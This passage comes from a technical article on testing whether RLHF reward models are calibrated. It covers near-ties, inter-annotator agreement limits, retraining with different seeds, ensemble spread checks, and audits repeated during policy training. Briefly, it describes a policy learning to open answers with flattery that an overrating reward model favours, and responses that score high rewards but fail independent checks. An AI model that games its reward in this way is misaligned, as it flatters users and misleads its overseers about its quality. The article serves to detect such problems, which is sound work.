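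The decomposition shows that neither B nor C gained information. Sharpness rose in both, while resolution stayed the same in B and halved in C. Rescaling removes all of B's excess over A's Brier score and half of C's. The log loss leads to the same conclusion.

### Near-ties and topics

Rescaled model C passes any calibration test that pools all pairs, because its errors on near-ties and clear pairs cancel. Testing the two kinds of pair separately reveals the errors, but the evaluator first has to identify the near-ties.

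The votes used to identify near-ties can't also serve as the test outcomes. Suppose four people judge each pair and the evaluator selects the pairs that split 2–2. Every response selected this way has half the votes, so any forecast other than 50% looks wrong. But in the example, 29% of the selected pairs would be clear ones on which the panel happened to split, and model A's 80% forecasts for them would be correct. One panel should therefore sort the pairs and another should supply the outcomes. Larger panels also make fewer sorting errors. With ten votes per pair, and splits from 4–6 to 6–4 counting as near-ties, about 15% of the selected pairs would be clear ones. With twenty votes and splits from 8–12 to 12–8, the share falls to 4%.

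Even a well-calibrated model will be somewhat overconfident on near-ties if nothing in the text shows that opinion is divided. A fair test therefore measures whether the error on near-ties grew after the change, without requiring every forecast to be 50%.

Errors can cancel between topics in the same way. Suppose a reward model gives its favoured response a 75% chance on both coding and poetry prompts, but people agree with it on 90% of the coding pairs and 60% of the poetry pairs. With equal numbers of each, the model looks perfectly calibrated. A developer can fix this because the topic is clear from the prompt. Doubling the reward gaps on coding prompts and cutting those on poetry prompts to 37% of their size would make the forecasts match the agreement rates on both topics. But the developer can't rescale near-ties the same way, because nobody has voted on the responses that a policy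 writes during training.

An evaluator who tests many topics should expect false alarms. If a model is perfectly calibrated on 20 topics, testing each at the usual 5% level will produce about one false alarm.

### What a second vote adds

An evaluator who has two votes per pair does not need to sort the pairs to measure how much information the scores miss. Among pairs for which model C forecasts 80%, people choose the first response 65% of the time. If these pairs were all alike, two people would both choose it 0.65² = 42.25% of the time. But half are clear and half are near-ties, so both choose it ½(0.8² + 0.5²) = 44.5% of the time. The difference, 0.0225, is the variance of the true preference shares among pairs with the same forecast, and it equals the part of model C's Brier score that recalibration cannot remove. For models A and B, the difference is zero.

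The same calculation over all the pairs gives the highest resolution that any reward model could reach:

highest resolution = ( agreement rate − ½ ) / 2

The formula assumes that the order of responses is random and that the two voters are drawn independently from the same population. In the example, two people agree on 59% of pairs, so resolution can be at most 0.045, which model A reaches. The contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, which implies a maximum resolution of about 0.113 and a Brier score of at least 0.137. Their agreement rate determines the highest possible resolution but not the highest possible accuracy.

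This limit gives a quick check for overconfidence. A calibrated model's sharpness equals its resolution, so sharpness above the limit proves that the model is miscalibrated. Models B and C, at 0.117 and 0.09, are both well above the limit of 0.045. The check requires only the model's forecasts and the agreement rate, but it can't detect arbitrary distinctions that have replaced real ones without raising total sharpness.

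### Retraining with different random seeds

A random seed determines a reward model's randomly initialized weights, if it has any, and the order of its training data. If a developer retrains the model with another seed, gaps that reflect the data should keep their sign, while gaps that reflect chance will often reverse. Reversals of large gaps matter most, because a small gap can reverse without much effect. Two versions of model C would agree on every clear pair but on only half of the near-ties, so a quarter of all gaps would change sign. Model B would pass this test, because stretching a gap can't reverse it.

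Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same set of about 50,000 preference pairs with the same settings. The models' scores for the same answer about who created Superman varied widely. The researchers also measured the variance of the ten models' scores on four sets of pairs from RewardBench and described the disagreement as substantial. The revised version of *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024), by the same researchers, reports that the scores lie on a scale from 1 to 20.

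| Type of pair | Mean variance of the chosen response's score | Mean variance of the gap | Median variance of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 1.38 |
| Difficult chat | 4.95 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Most of the models' disagreement about scores disappears when they compare two responses to the same prompt, because any constant a model adds to both scores cancels out. On reasoning pairs, the ten models gave almost identical score differences. *RewardUQ* warns that such constants can inflate uncertainty estimates and adds a training penalty that keeps rewards centred on zero.

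The models disagreed more seriously about chat responses. A median variance of 1.38 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, about 16% of models would reverse an average gap of 1.2 points, but only 2% would reverse one of 2.4. Banerjee and colleagues don't report how often the gaps actually changed sign, which is the figure needed for this test.

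The experiment probably understates the disagreement between fully separate reward models. The team trained one complete model, froze it, and then trained ten versions of its final layer, which has only 2,048 weights. All ten therefore used the same internal representation of the text. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that were about equally accurate on familiar data. They disagreed more on unfamiliar responses, especially if their base models had been pretrained with different seeds. Given the same 16 responses, two such models scored different responses highest more than half the time. Most developers can't afford to repeat pretraining, but they can retrain the reward model from a different base model.

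Estimating the variance in rewards takes at least a handful of retrained models. In simulations by Banerjee and colleagues, a policy that ignored uncertainty in the rewards had a 3.4% chance of ending up worse than it started. Using the variance among five reward models lowered this chance to 2.3%, and using ten lowered it to 1.3%. With only three models, the variance estimate was so noisy that the chance rose to 5.2%.

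Averaging the retrained models' scores also removes some of the uninformative spread, because random distinctions tend to cancel out while consistent ones remain. But *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* points out that an average of calibrated forecasts is not necessarily calibrated, so the developer should recalibrate the average.

### Comparing spread with error

Retraining a reward model with different seeds detects only distinctions that vary from run to run, so it misses errors that all the runs share. If annotators favoured longer answers in the training data, the model may learn to favour length whatever the seed, and the resulting reward gaps will keep their sign.

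Weather forecasters face the same problem with ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that start from slightly different estimates of the current weather. They compare the spread of the ensemble with its actual error. If the spread reflects the real uncertainty, the observed weather should behave like one more member of the ensemble. For an ensemble of m forecasts, this implies

average squared error of the ensemble mean = (1 + 1/m) × average variance of the members

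Forecasters also check that errors are larger on days when the ensemble members differ more. An ensemble whose errors exceed its spread is too narrow. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) calls such forecasts under-dispersed, or overconfident.

To apply this comparison to reward models, the evaluator converts each retrained model's gap into a probability that people prefer one response, then compares the average probability with the share of a large panel that prefers it. Suppose ten models give an average probability of about 80% for the longer of two responses, with a standard deviation of 2 points, but the panel splits evenly. Based on the spread, the expected squared error is 0.00044. The actual squared error is 0.3² = 0.09, about 200 times larger, so the models must share a mistake.

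A panel's vote is noisy, and this noise adds to the squared error. For a panel of 20 people who are evenly divided, it adds 0.0125 on average. The evaluator should subtract this amount before making the comparison. The panel must also represent the people whose preferences matter. If it shares the annotators' bias, the spread and the error will match, and the evaluator will not notice the bias.

### How many pairs and votes the tests need

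Large faults are easy to detect. Among 100 pairs that model C forecasts at 80%, we would expect people to prefer the first response in about 65, give or take 5, so the shortfall from 80 is unlikely to be chance. Detecting the loss that remains after rescaling takes more data. An evaluator would need about 290 pairs, with one vote each, to have an 80% chance of finding the difference between model A and rescaled model C at the 5% significance level. Those two models' forecasts differ by 15 percentage points on every pair. If they differed by only 5, the evaluator would need about 2,600 pairs.

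The reliability curve is harder to estimate than an average score. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that when forecasts can take any value, the error in the CORP curve shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving the error takes eight times as many pairs. In their simulations, CORP had a smaller average error than every binning method they tried, at all sample sizes.

The best way to allocate a fixed number of votes depends on the test. For the diagram, the decomposition and the rescaling, 1,000 pairs with one vote each are at least as informative as 250 pairs with four. The other tests need repeated votes on the same pair. Finding model C's missing variance of 0.0225 would take about 800 pairs with two votes each, and sorting out near-ties takes many more votes per pair. A sensible design collects one vote on most pairs and many votes on a smaller random sample.

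The evaluator should count each person's vote as a separate outcome or use the share of votes, because majority labels make correct forecasts look underconfident.

### Calibration on the policy's current outputs

All of these tests cover only the responses in the held-out pairs, but reinforcement learning changes the responses that the reward model has to score. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a reward model that can't represent people's preferences exactly learns the best approximation for the responses in its training data. As the policy changes, a different approximation would be best, so the old model pushes the policy in the wrong direction. Even unlimited labels on the original responses might not correct this.

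An audit before training is therefore not enough, and the evaluator should repeat it at intervals with responses from the current policy and new human votes. The sample should include pairs of current responses, because the policy learns from differences between them. It should also pair current responses with responses from the starting policy, which can reveal an error that affects all current responses equally. For example, if the policy has learned to open every answer with flattery and the reward model overrates this by 2 points, the gap between two current answers is unaffected, but the gap between a current answer and one from the starting policy is 2 points too high in the current answer's favor.

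*Helping or Herding?* found that disagreement between reward models tends to grow as a policy trains on one of them, so rising disagreement is a useful warning that needs no new human labels. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends tracking this disagreement along with the distribution of scores and any responses that get unusually high rewards but do poorly on independent checks. It also recommends testing the policy with a measure other than the reward model used to train it.

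Calibration sometimes holds under drift. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) followed a reward based on a language model's judgments while a policy with 1.7 billion parameters trained on it for 100 steps. An answer key, which the reward never used, showed whether each of the policy's 25,600 answers was correct. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy. An average can hide errors that cancel, but the reward's individual probabilities also tracked accuracy about twice as closely as those of an ordinary judge. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from a short run on questions with definite answers. A similar study of preferences would need people to judge samples throughout training, because preferences have no answer key.

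Developers can also update the reward model as the policy changes. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) continually adapted a reward model to the policy's latest responses, and the policy's true reward rose faster than with a fixed reward model. But each update changes the reward model, so an earlier scaling factor may no longer suit it.

A developer can repeat the audit during training with a modest number of judgments. Five checks, each with 500 pairs and four votes per pair, would take 10,000. The developer can track the best scaling factor from one check to the next. If it falls, the reward gaps have become too wide for the responses the policy now writes, and the developer can scale down the rewards, strengthen the drift penalty or collect new preference data. If rescaling no longer brings the loss close to its earlier level, the policy's responses may have become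 harder for people to tell apart, which would lower agreement between voters. The developer should check for this before concluding that the reward model has become worse at predicting what people prefer.
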